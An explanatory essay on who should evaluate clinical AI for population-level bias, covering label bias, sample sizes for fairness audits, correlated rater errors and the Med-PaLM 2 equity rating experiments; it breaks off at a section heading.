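# Who should evaluate clinical AI for population-level bias: developers, safety teams or independent clinicians

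## What population-level bias is, and who could check for it

Clinical AI is software that helps with medical decisions by estimating a patient's risk, reading a scan or answering a question in words. Engineers train it on examples instead of writing its medical rules by hand, and many of those examples are clinicians' judgments, such as the diagnosis in a record, the outline of a tumour on a scan or the score a physician gave to a draft answer. If clinicians have judged one group of patients less well than another, a system that reproduces their judgments will reproduce that bias too. This makes it hard to say who should check the system. Clinicians are the obvious people to ask whether a medical answer is right, but they may not be able to find bias that the system learned from their own judgments.

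### A gap that no single case shows

Population-level bias is a systematic difference in how well a system serves different groups of patients, and it is visible only when someone compares many cases. An isolated error, such as a tenfold overdose in one answer, could affect any patient, and any pharmacist who reads the answer will catch it.

In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI system advises whether patients with borderline chest pain should have a heart scan that day or go home with a follow-up appointment. Guidelines allow either. Over two years the system advises on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and later records show that 100 people in each group had a blocked artery. The system had sent 80 of those 100 men for a scan, and 65 of those 100 women. A cardiologist who reviews the file of any of the 35 women sent home will probably approve the decision, because the pain was atypical,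 the heart tracing was normal and she had an appointment for the following week. The files of the 20 men sent home look much the same. Nobody can identify a wrong decision in any single file, but women with a blocked artery were 1.75 times as likely as men with one to be sent home.

A doctor on the ward would have trouble noticing the gap. If n patients of each sex have the disease, the standard error of the difference between the two rates (roughly, how far chance alone tends to move it) is √(0.80 × 0.20/n + 0.65 × 0.35/n). For a doctor who has seen ten such men and ten such women, that is about 20 percentage points, which is larger than the true gap of 15. With 100 of each, it falls to about 6, and the gap starts to become noticeable.

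The comparison also depends on the later records. If the department had only counted how many men and women the system sent for scans, a difference could have meant either bias or that the men were more often ill. Evaluators have to choose which gap to measure, and the choice matters because, as *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* points out, fairness has several mathematical definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

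The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses a definition close to this but wider. Its draft guidance of January 2025 describes AI bias as a tendency to produce "incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way", in all or only some of the intended patients, so a fault that harmed everyone equally would count. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing this guidance is a top priority for the agency in fiscal 2027, though the final version will not be binding. *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, uses the narrower definition, a difference in performance or treatment between people or subgroups. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* gives an example that fits both definitions. Software for pulse oximeters, the finger clips that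 estimate blood oxygen, is less accurate on darker skin, and a patient cannot detect this from a single reading.

### What the systems learn from

The evidence covers two kinds of system. Risk-prediction models turn a patient's data into a number or a category, such as the chance of deterioration or the presence of a tumour. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, describe them as built for one predefined input, endpoint and clinical setting. Language models write text, and a single model may summarise notes, suggest diagnoses and answer patients. Both kinds learn what counts as a good output from a training signal, which consists of labels, ratings, rubrics or records.

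Risk models usually learn from labels attached to past cases. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls these labels the "ground truth" that models learn to replicate, and notes that medical data contain too few diagnoses for people who had poor care or trouble getting any. Someone whose illness no doctor found goes into the training data as healthy. Labelling errors can also start with one clinician. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) gives the example of a less experienced radiologist whose mistakes affect one population because the centre mainly serves that population. Sometimes the label is a proxy, a quantity that is easy to record and stands in for the one that matters. US risk algorithms used healthcare costs as a proxy for illness and, according to *Virtual medicine*, underestimated the needs of Black patients.

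Language models learn first from large bodies of text and then from judgments of their answers. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians can contribute to the second stage. For each of 7,034 medical questions, three physicians independently picked the better of two answers, and the majority choice became the reference. A language model then drafted a rubric (a written list of criteria for grading an answer) to fit that choice. One physician corrected the draft and a second audited the corrections, and they repeated this until both accepted the rubric. In all, 111 physicians took part. When developers train a model on rubrics, another language model, called an AI judge, typically scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

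Rubrics were first used to test models, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) traces how researchers also came to use them as training rewards. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians whose feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) randomly split HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, into 4,000 conversations for training and 1,000 for evaluation. This guards against a model that has merely memorised the answers, but not against a habit the physicians share, because a random split leaves that habit in both sets.

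### How evaluators measure a difference

Subgroup analysis means measuring performance separately for each group of patients, as with the men and women above. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* warns that coarse racial and ethnic labels can hide a model's failure to diagnose disease in particular communities. Finer groups contain fewer patients, however, so their results vary more by chance. In a counterfactual test, the evaluator instead gives the system the same case several times and changes only the patient's identity or circumstances.

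External validation measures a system's performance on patients from a place or time that contributed no data to building it. (AI engineers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development, a usage the FDA asks device makers to avoid.) *The New Gravity* describes a pneumonia detector that had partly learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. That shortcut would also raise the detector's score in a test on images from the same hospitals. Internal tests of bias fixes have the same limit. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* concludes that success on a developer's internal test set does not show whether a reduction in bias will hold with other scanners, workflows and patient populations.

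The usual summary score for a risk model is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it can miss serious unfairness. If a model scores every woman's risk ten points too low, the order among women stays the same, and so does their AUROC. But if the hospital scans everyone above a fixed threshold, fewer ill women get a scan. In experiments on mammograms with simulated label errors, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* found that subgroup performance differed notably depending on whether the threshold was set using an unbiased set of cases.

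Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people judging the same cases reach the same verdict. Researchers often report it as kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study were unanimous on 55.2% of questions, with a kappa of 0.47, which is usually called moderate. Developers like high agreement because it makes training steadier, and *RubricsTree* (2026) trains on only the HealthBench criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. But kappa can be equally high whether raters agree because they are right or because they all miss the same thing.

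### The candidates

Seven kinds of evaluator come up in the debate, and they differ in what they can observe and in what they would lose if bias were found.

| Evaluator | What they can see | What they stand to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, the model's internals, logs of use; seldom what later happened to patients | Sales and reputation, against the cost of a scandal or lawsuit later |
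| Internal safety team (the developer's staff or contractors who test a system before and after release) | Much of what the developer sees | Their jobs and standing in the company; pressure to meet a release date |
| Clinicians hired by the developer | The cases and answers the company sends them | Fees and further work; a finding may also count against their own earlier ratings |
| Clinicians who use the system | Their own patients, one at a time | Time saved, against blame if they follow bad advice |
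| Outside researchers and hospitals | Researchers: outputs, and whatever records they can obtain. Hospitals: outcomes for their own patients | Publications and safer care; they may fear losing access, or regret a purchase |
| Health equity experts (specialists in unfair differences in health between groups, who may or may not be physicians) | Known patterns of unequal care, and signs of them in an answer; seldom the full data | Professional standing tied to finding such differences |
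| Patients | Their own care and its consequences, including circumstances the record omits | Their health |

Clinicians fill two of these rows and often staff several others, but the setting matters more than the profession. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* had physicians note bias concerns while they scored a language model's responses, without a predetermined measure of fairness. Physicians working that way can notice a stereotype in an answer, but they could not have found the emergency department's gap without counting.

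In *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI*, a study based on workshops about medical imaging, some participants wanted industry to produce the early evidence and independent hospital staff, perhaps with clinical physicists, to do the local testing and long-term evaluation. Their reason was conflict of interest. This is workshop opinion, and a hospital that has just paid for a system has an interest of its own, but hospitals can count cases and follow patients afterwards to see the outcomes.

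### Three meanings of "independent"

Most people call an evaluator independent if it neither built the system nor takes pay or direction from its developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply this test strictly, though to the most capable general-purpose AI rather than to medical products. They hold that a company's internal audit department falls short even when it has some separation from the product teams. A fee that doesn't depend on the result isn't enough either, since an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on a favorable report. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they would prefer ways of paying auditors that don't leave them financially dependent on the companies they audit. They also concede that outsiders tend to have the credibility insiders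 lack but not the access insiders have.

The second meaning is access, which requires more than a login. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, require that evaluators choose their methods, interpret their results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and data. Evaluators must also be able to run the tests, repeat them and continue the work over time. Among twelve African evaluation projects, groups that designed an evaluation but didn't control its resources were at most partially independent.

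Experiments can help show how much access a bias check needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and had an automated auditor estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditing model, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs more outputs. These were toy models with five inputs, and measuring a gap in predictions doesn't require knowing who was actually ill. But if the result carries over to medicine, an outside evaluator with limited bargaining power should probably ask for patient records before model weights.

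The third meaning is independence of errors, the degree to which an evaluator's mistakes differ from those in the training signal. Evaluators can lack it even when they have no commercial interest in the product. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation* describes a chatbot that asks patients about their social circumstances. The co-founder with a commercial interest wrote the instructions but took no part in the scoring. A social worker, a nurse practitioner and a physician, none with a commercial interest, rated the chatbot. All three had also joined the discussions that shaped it, and the study reports that this may have affected the scores.

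Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured how flawed reference outlines distort estimates of bias. They used breast scans that each had two outlines of the tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by an automatic tool that was less accurate for younger women. They trained a model on the expert outlines and scored its overlap with each set on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the best- and worst-served age groups was 0.040 when measured against the expert outlines and 0.056 against the automatic ones, an overstatement of 40%. A second model, trained on the automatic outlines, had a gap of 0.066 when measured against the expert outlines.

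In that case, the labels used to measure the bias exaggerated it. Labels can also hide bias, when a model has learned their errors and so matches them. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, note that detecting such label bias typically takes clean annotations, which are rarely available. Their workaround compares the labels with a model's confident predictions, but its repair step still relies on someone correctly identifying the group with the cleaner labels. The breast-scan study used the radiologists' outlines as the cleaner labels, on the assumption that they were the least affected. For the emergency department, the natural choice of reviewer would be a cardiologist with no tie to the company and full access to the files. But if she learned the same rule of thumb about women's chest pain as the colleagues whose decisions trained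 the system, she will approve the 35 files too.

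## The statistical argument that raters cannot see an error they share

A short algebraic argument explains why the cardiologist approves all 35 files, and why a hundred colleagues with her training would probably do the same. It also shows that a group of clinicians that shares a blind spot can still uncover it if someone designs the check well.

### The model

Suppose physicians score how urgently patients need a heart scan, from 0 to 10, and the patients belong to group A or group B. For a patient in group B,

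rating = true need + s + noise,

and for a patient in group A the same formula holds without s. True need is the score that someone who knew all the facts would give. Noise is one physician's own slip on one case, and it is as likely to be too high as too low. The shared error, s, is the amount by which these physicians as a body misjudge group B. If s is −1.5, they typically score such patients a point and a half too low.

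Averaging reduces the random noise but not the shared error. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.15 points, averaging n ratings reduces it to 1.15/√n, or about 0.1 with 100 physicians. The shared error remains −1.5 points. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) make the same point in *Measurement and Fairness*, where the average of many measurements converges on a person's true height only if the ruler is unbiased. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so averaging a million profiles would still overstate the difference between the sexes.

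A system trained on the physicians' ratings learns whatever is regular in them. The noise has no pattern to learn, but the shared error does, and with enough cases the system's score for a group B patient settles at true need + s_train, where s_train is the shared error of the physicians who supplied the training signal. Auditors then compare that score with their own judgment, which contains their own shared error, s_audit. The gap they find is

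(true need + s_train) − (true need + s_audit) = s_train − s_audit.

If two patients, one from each group, both have a true need of 7 and s_train is −1.5, the system scores the group A patient 7 and the group B patient 5.5. Whether the auditors see the 5.5 as an error depends on who they are.

| Who checks the score of 5.5 | Their own error for group B | Score they think right | Gap they find |
|---|---|---|---|
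| Auditors with the same error as the training raters | −1.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Auditors with a smaller error | −0.5 | 6.5 | −1.0 |
| An unbiased measure | 0 | 7.0 | −1.5 |
| Auditors with a larger error | −2.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |

The auditors in the last row would report that the system favours group B. Similarly, if the developer corrected the system so that it scored both patients 7, auditors with an error of −1.5 would find it 1.5 points too generous to group B and might well ask the developer to undo the correction.

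The model is crude because it gives every physician the same s and every patient in group B the same penalty, while real errors vary with the rater and the complaint. But the subtraction still works on averages, so auditors can find only the difference between the average error in the training signal and their own average error.

### Why a larger panel helps so little

The usual answer to unreliable ratings is to hire more raters, and the theory behind this dates to 1785. The Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority verdict 92% of the time.

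Independence is the hard condition to meet here, and a secret ballot does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that can lead voters to make the same errors even when none influences another, including shared evidence, shared concepts and a shared methodology. Physicians share all three. They read the same chart, and many learned from the same textbooks what a "typical" heart attack looks like.

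A formula for the cost of this dependence comes from survey statistics. If each rater's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation r, the variance of the average of n ratings is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n−1)r). A panel of m fully independent raters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the real panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

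When raters' errors correlate at r = 0.3, 100 raters are equivalent to 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent raters. Ten raters are equivalent to 2.7, and no panel, however large, can exceed 1/r, which is 3.33.

In the worked example, the correlation is 0.3 when half the patients are in group B. The shared error is then −1.5 for half the cases and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.56, which is 30% of the total once the noise variance of 1.31 is added. If only 5% of patients are in group B, r drops to about 0.08 and the same 100 raters appear equivalent to nearly 12 independent ones, although their shared error on group B has not changed. A correlation measured over all patients can therefore make a panel look fairly independent even when its raters share an error on a minority of patients.

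AI judges show the effect clearly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically, counting the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Models from different companies were almost as correlated as models from the same one, and asking them to reason step by step before answering increased the correlation. The task was not medical and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to medical grading. People did better on the same material, with Kohli estimating that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four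 and six independent ones. But because a human majority also set the correct answers, any mistake that most of the 100 people made would have counted as correct.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, analyzed the case where the common cause is the evidence itself. Their jurors see the same evidence and interpret it independently, each with a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors reduces the effect of individual misreadings but can't correct misleading evidence, so the majority's accuracy rises only toward the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If a patient's chart would mislead even an ideal reader in one case out of five, the majority verdict of any number of physicians would be right at most 80% of the time.

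When the shared influence makes most raters more likely to be wrong than right, a bigger panel makes the majority answer less accurate. Suppose each physician is right only 40% of the time about women with a particular pattern of chest pain. A majority of three is right 35% of the time, a majority of 11 about 25%, and a majority of 101 about 2%. The three-physician majorities in Lyu and colleagues' study should give a better reference answer on most medical questions, but they would entrench any mistake that most physicians share.

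### Why agreement proves little

When two raters judge the same group B patient, the difference between their scores is

(true need + s + noise₁) − (true need + s + noise₂) = noise₁ − noise₂.

The shared error has dropped out, so no statistic based on how far raters differ can detect it. Statistics that measure how closely ratings move together are worse, because a shared error adds to what the ratings have in common. If true need varies with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups, the correlation between two raters' scores is 0.75 without a shared error and 0.78 with the shared error of −1.5 points, so the biased panel looks slightly more reliable.

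Jacobs and Wallach describe this as the difference between reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated, and validity, which is whether it is right. Researchers often argue that a new measure is valid by showing that it correlates with established ones. Jacobs and Wallach warn that this gives "a false sense of security" if nobody has properly validated the established measures, since two instruments with the same flaw will agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies their framework to AI judges. Close agreement with physicians' scores shows that an AI judge can replace them, but the judge will also miss the errors that physicians miss.

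Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had made errors independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised a method for combining ratings when several observers have recorded the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. It starts from a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each observer departs from it. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the observers who look accurate, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. The method is good at finding a careless observer, but in its standard form it treats observers' errors as independent once the true answer is fixed, and it has no outside source for that answer. If four out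 of five physicians underrate women's chest pain, the method will tend to accept their answer and count the fifth physician as wrong. In Kohli's test, it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote, 70.7% against 72.0%.

A developer who drops physicians with low agreement scores may be discarding the only raters whose errors differ from everyone else's. Averaging also dilutes their scores. If a fifth of the auditors have no shared error and the rest have −1.5, the panel's average error is −1.2, and it finds a gap of only 0.3 points. Reporting the two sets of auditors separately would show them 1.5 points apart on group B and in agreement on group A. The developer still wouldn't know which set is right, but would know to investigate the group B ratings. This requires recruiting raters who differ, and experiments have measured how far physicians, equity specialists and the public disagree.

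### How many patients a check needs

Even an evaluator with no shared error has to contend with chance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases an audit needs. Suppose a system misses 10% of ill patients in group A and 15% in group B, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no difference. With equal groups, the number of ill patients needed in each is

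(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 683.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Only patients who have the condition count, because only they can be missed. If 5% of patients have it, the auditor needs roughly 13,700 patients in each group. The gap in the emergency department was three times as wide, 20% against 35%, so detecting it would take about 135 ill patients of each sex. The department had 100 of each, which gave it about a two-in-three chance of finding the gap even with complete records.

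A clinician who sees 20 patients a day for 220 days a year sees 4,400 a year. At 5% prevalence, 220 of them have the condition, and if those are split evenly between the two groups, she would need more than six years to see 683 ill patients in group B. If group B makes up 8% of her patients, she would need almost 39 years. Over one year in the evenly split practice, the system would miss 11 ill patients in group A and 16 or 17 in group B. She would have to notice those five or six extra misses without a tally, and she often never hears what happened to a missed patient.

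Large datasets can also have too few patients from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a set of 20,413 patients used for predicting acute kidney injury, of whom 14,774 were White, 1,584 Black and 508 Asian. If 5% of each group had a given condition, there would be 79 ill Black patients to compare with 739 ill White ones. If a model missed 15% of those Black patients and 10% of those White patients, an audit would detect the difference only about 22% of the time.

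An audit that is too small usually reports "no significant difference", which readers easily take for a clean result. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built synthetic patient data with known disparities to test how an audit procedure fails. They point out that a clean result has at least three explanations: there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to resolve anything. The output looks the same in each case. Across 15 ways of dividing the patients, the size of the raw gap predicted only loosely which gaps reached statistical significance (a rank correlation of 0.56). The gap divided by the smallest gap the audit could have detected was a better predictor (0.78). Their tool for diagnosing the cause of a disparity classified all 144 controlled cases correctly when given the right columns of data. When given the wrong columns,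 it classified none of 48 correctly and gave no warning. The patients were synthetic, but small groups also limit what an audit of real patients can detect, and an audit report that omits its smallest detectable gap is hard to interpret.

The choice of null hypothesis also determines who benefits from a small sample. Singh and colleagues designed their test for outside auditors, who assume the model is fair and look for evidence against it. They note that internal audits may prefer to swap the hypotheses, so that the data can support a positive finding of fairness. The swap removes the advantage a small sample gives the developer under the usual test, because too little data then leaves fairness unproven.

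A shared error is another possible explanation beyond those listed in *KAISEN*, and more data cannot rule it out. If auditors shared the training raters' error of −1.5 and reviewed 13,700 patients in each group, they would get a very precise estimate of zero for s_train − s_audit.

### How the same clinicians can find their own error

Clinicians can still be useful auditors of a system that learned from clinicians. The algebra is based on the assumptions that auditors know which group each patient belongs to and judge the system against their own opinion. If the evaluator changes either condition, the conclusion no longer follows.

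If group identity is hidden, physicians cannot mark patients down for being in group B. Any remaining error affects both groups equally and cancels when the evaluator compares them. In the worked example, auditors with an error of −1.5 would score both patients 7 from an anonymous file, and the full 1.5-point gap between their score and the system's 5.5 would be visible.

Blinding protects an audit only to the extent that auditors can't tell which group a patient belongs to. If they correctly recognise a share q of the group B patients and wrongly take a share f of the group A patients for group B, the gap they find shrinks to −1.5 × (1 − (q − f)). With q at 60% and f at 20%, they find 0.9 points of the 1.5. Deleting the patient's name and race may not achieve much, because clinical data carry many traces of identity. *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research* covers 111,078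 notes on 44,244 young patients. A statistical model could predict a patient's race or ethnicity from only the sleep-related keywords that primary care providers had used, with an average AUROC of 0.72. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, and *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports the same for medical images. Software made all of these identifications, and a physician reading a blood pressure chart probably can't match it, so blinding is likely to work better on human raters than on AI judges.

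A note can also pass on an earlier clinician's opinion without revealing who the patient is. *Negative Patient Descriptors* used software to find negative descriptions of patients in medical notes and study how their use varied with race. An auditor who reads that a patient's pain was "atypical", or that the patient was difficult, inherits that judgment even if the patient's name has been removed. In Dietrich and List's terms, the bias is now in the evidence rather than the jurors, so blinding the jurors has no effect on it.

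**Randomising identity.** An evaluator can also assign the label at random instead of removing it. Physicians rate the same written cases, each randomly described as a patient from group A or group B. True need has the same distribution under both labels, so the difference between the two average ratings estimates s, and nobody has to know the right answer to any case. With the spread of scores assumed above, fewer than 40 ratings under each label, each from a different physician, would give an 80% chance of detecting an error of 1.5 points.

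A counterfactual test applies this design to a system. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* describes one that used dental X-rays. The test measures how the model reacts to the demographic label, so a physician who shares a large error with other raters can run it as well as anyone.

The counterfactual test fails when the right answer depends on identity. Age and sex change the probability of many diseases, so a different recommendation may be good medicine. Evaluators then have to decide how large a difference is justified, and that decision again depends on their shared beliefs. The test can also pass a system that gives the same advice to patients who need different advice, and this failure is harder to notice. In a study by Sjoding and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues summarise, dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring pulse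 oximeter reading of 92% or more was three times as frequent in Black patients as in White patients. A system that gives the same advice for a reading of 92% whatever the patient's race would pass the test, but it would send more Black patients home short of oxygen.

**Checking against outcomes.** An evaluator can also compare the system's advice with later findings instead of asking for opinions. Whether an artery was blocked doesn't depend on what the cardiologist expected, so auditors can make this comparison even if they share the system's error. This is the only one of the three remedies that measures the harm itself, and it needs the large numbers of patients worked out above.

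Its weakness is that somebody has to record the outcome, and that record can be biased too, as it was with healthcare costs. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) studied this problem in criminal justice, where risk tools aim to predict reoffending but researchers can observe only rearrest. They showed that a tool can look fair when judged by arrests but be unfair as a predictor of offences. For COMPAS, a widely debated US tool, they asked what would follow if white and Black defendants reoffended at the same rate but police caught fewer of the white reoffenders. Under most assumptions about how the tool had scored the uncaught offenders, the gaps in error rates between the two groups were larger than those measured against arrests.

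Their method also applies to the emergency department. Suppose later records there had shown no gap, with the system missing 20 of 100 ill men and 20 of 100 ill women. Now suppose another 20 of the 1,000 women had blocked arteries that nobody ever diagnosed. The true miss rate for women would then lie between 17% (20 of 120), if the system had sent all 20 undiagnosed women for a scan, and 33% (40 of 120), if it had sent them all home. The upper figure is much more likely, since a scan would probably have found the blockage. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) traces research on this pattern, called "selective labels", in which the decision under review determines whose outcome gets recorded.

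Fogliato and colleagues suggest that auditors calculate how much bias in the recorded outcome would overturn their finding. For this department, seven undiagnosed women among all those sent home would raise the true miss rate from 20% to 25%.

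## Rating experiments that compare physicians, equity experts, the public and AI judges

When a language model answers health questions from the public, there is seldom a record of what happened to the people who asked, so evaluators mostly have to ask people to read the answers and report any bias they see. If auditors can find only the difference between their own errors and those in the training signal, the amount of bias they report should depend on who they are. Much of the evidence on this comes from Google's tests of its medical language model, Med-PaLM 2. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models*, collected 17,099 ratings from physicians, health equity experts and members of the public.

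### The raters and the questions

The 11 physicians worked in the United States, Britain and India and had practised for 6 to 20 years after specialist training. The nine health equity experts came from fields such as social work, epidemiology and public health, and five also had medical training. That overlap probably makes the measured difference between the two groups smaller. The 262 members of the public, whom the study calls consumers, came from US survey panels chosen to match the population by age and race. All 282 raters were paid.

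Raters said whether an answer contained bias and, if so, which of six kinds: being inaccurate for some groups, leaving out their experience, using a stereotype, ignoring the social causes of unequal health, accepting a prejudiced premise in the question, or risking depriving some group of care or information. A reader can often recognise these faults in a single answer. Reading single answers would not reveal a gap like the one in the emergency department, because each file there looked acceptable. Pfohl and colleagues accept that their method does not reveal effects on patients' health.

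Ordinary health questions rarely provoke a biased answer, so the team assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to draw out bias, with 4,619 items in total. Some questions have an offensive premise, some sound innocent but touch on known inequalities in US healthcare, and others concern tropical diseases. Equity experts flagged bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% of answers to common health searches.

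Med-PaLM 2 generated most of the collection, 3,558 questions, by varying 121 earlier ones. The team had chosen those 121 because at least one of three physicians had seen bias in the model's answer. Any bias that all three physicians missed in that first round was therefore unlikely to influence the later questions.

### How often each group reported bias

The three groups can be compared most directly on a set of 240 questions, 140 ordinary and 100 adversarial. At least three people from each group rated nearly every answer.

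| Raters | Ratings that reported bias | Answers that a majority flagged | Agreement beyond chance (1 is complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| Health equity experts | 22.0% | 8.0% | 0.12 |
| Consumers | 42.9% | 21.0% | 0.02 |

On these questions, equity experts reported bias almost three times as often as physicians. Across all of EquityMedQA, the two groups' rates were similar, with physicians flagging 14.1% of answers and equity experts 12.6%. Equity experts were more likely to report inaccuracy and lack of inclusion in answers about US health inequalities. Physicians flagged more answers to common health searches and to questions written by Med-PaLM 2. The raters saw 661 of those machine-written questions, more than from any other part of EquityMedQA, so the similar overall rates partly reflect the mix of questions. Physicians may have flagged more answers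 to the machine-written questions because those questions were derived from answers that physicians had flagged before.

Whether equity experts or physicians report more bias depends on the material they rate, so a developer who chose the questions could make either group look more vigilant.

The groups were also very small. One physician supplied more than 3,000 ratings, and the published confidence intervals treat every rating as independent. For equity experts on the mixed set, the interval runs from 19.1% to 25.0%. This accounts for chance variation in the ratings collected, but a different group of nine experts could easily have produced a rate outside that range.

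### Counting the flags

The percentage of "biased" answers also depends on how the evaluator combines ratings from several people. Pooling counts every rating separately. Under majority vote, an answer counts as biased if at least two of three raters flagged it, while under any-vote counting one flag is enough. For physicians on the mixed set, pooling gives 7.8% and majority vote gives 1.7%. The published agreement figures imply that any-vote counting gives about 20%. For equity experts, majority vote gives 8.0%, and the same calculation gives an any-vote rate between 45% and 52%. A company could therefore use the same physician ratings to report bias in about one answer in sixty or one in five.

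The rates differ so much because the raters seldom flagged the same answers. Two physicians gave the same verdict on about 87% of answers, but 92% of physicians' ratings were "no bias", and two people who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree about 86% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure in the table, corrects for this chance agreement and is 0.09. Pfohl and colleagues also report Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance alone would produce 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question. For the same physicians it is 0.74, which would make the panel look reliable if it were the only measure reported.

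Averaging normally helps when raters are noisy, but the flags here are so rare and scattered that a majority vote removes nearly all of them. That is an improvement only if a lone flag is usually a mistake rather than a problem the other two raters missed.

### Who is in the public panel

Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68.3% of their ratings, compared with 21.7% for those aged 65 or over. This age gap was widest for stereotypes, lack of inclusion and missing social explanations. Black consumers reported bias in 58.6% of their ratings and White consumers in 37.1%, and this difference remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age and gender. Men and women did not differ significantly.

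A developer could thus cut the reported rate by two thirds without changing the model's answers, by recruiting pensioners instead of students. Matching the panel to the national population, as Google did, prevents this, but it doesn't show which age group is right.

### Does a higher rate mean better detection?

There was no independent record of which answers were biased. Consumers may have noticed harms that experts have learned to overlook, or they may have flagged medical statements out of caution because they could not judge them. The questionnaire asked only about bias, so some raters may have used it to mark down answers that were poor but not biased. In earlier Google studies, bias was one of several quality measures, and raters reported much less of it.

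Direct comparisons between answers give some reason to think that the equity experts were responding to real differences. Raters compared answers to common health searches from Med-PaLM 2 and its predecessor, Med-PaLM, and said which was more biased, or that neither was. Physicians rated the newer model's answer less biased in 2.9% of cases and the older model's in 1.1%. For equity experts, the figures were 19.3% and 2.0%. If the equity experts had only been quicker to complain, their choices should have split about evenly, but they favoured the newer model by almost ten to one. They may still have been rewarding fuller answers, since the reason they cited most often was inclusiveness.

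Physicians had also written answers to these searches for an earlier study. Both expert groups rated Med-PaLM 2's answers as less biased more often when comparing them with the physicians' answers than when comparing them with the old model's. The physicians' answers were therefore a doubtful standard for judging the model's bias.

Pfohl and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test, in which raters judged pairs of questions together with the model's two answers. On the 102 pairs derived from hand-written questions, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings and equity experts in 18.3%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Before judging bias, raters had to decide whether the ideal answers to the two questions should differ. Physicians agreed only modestly on this (alpha 0.28), and equity experts agreed slightly less often than chance would predict (alpha −0.07).

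### False claims that most raters passed

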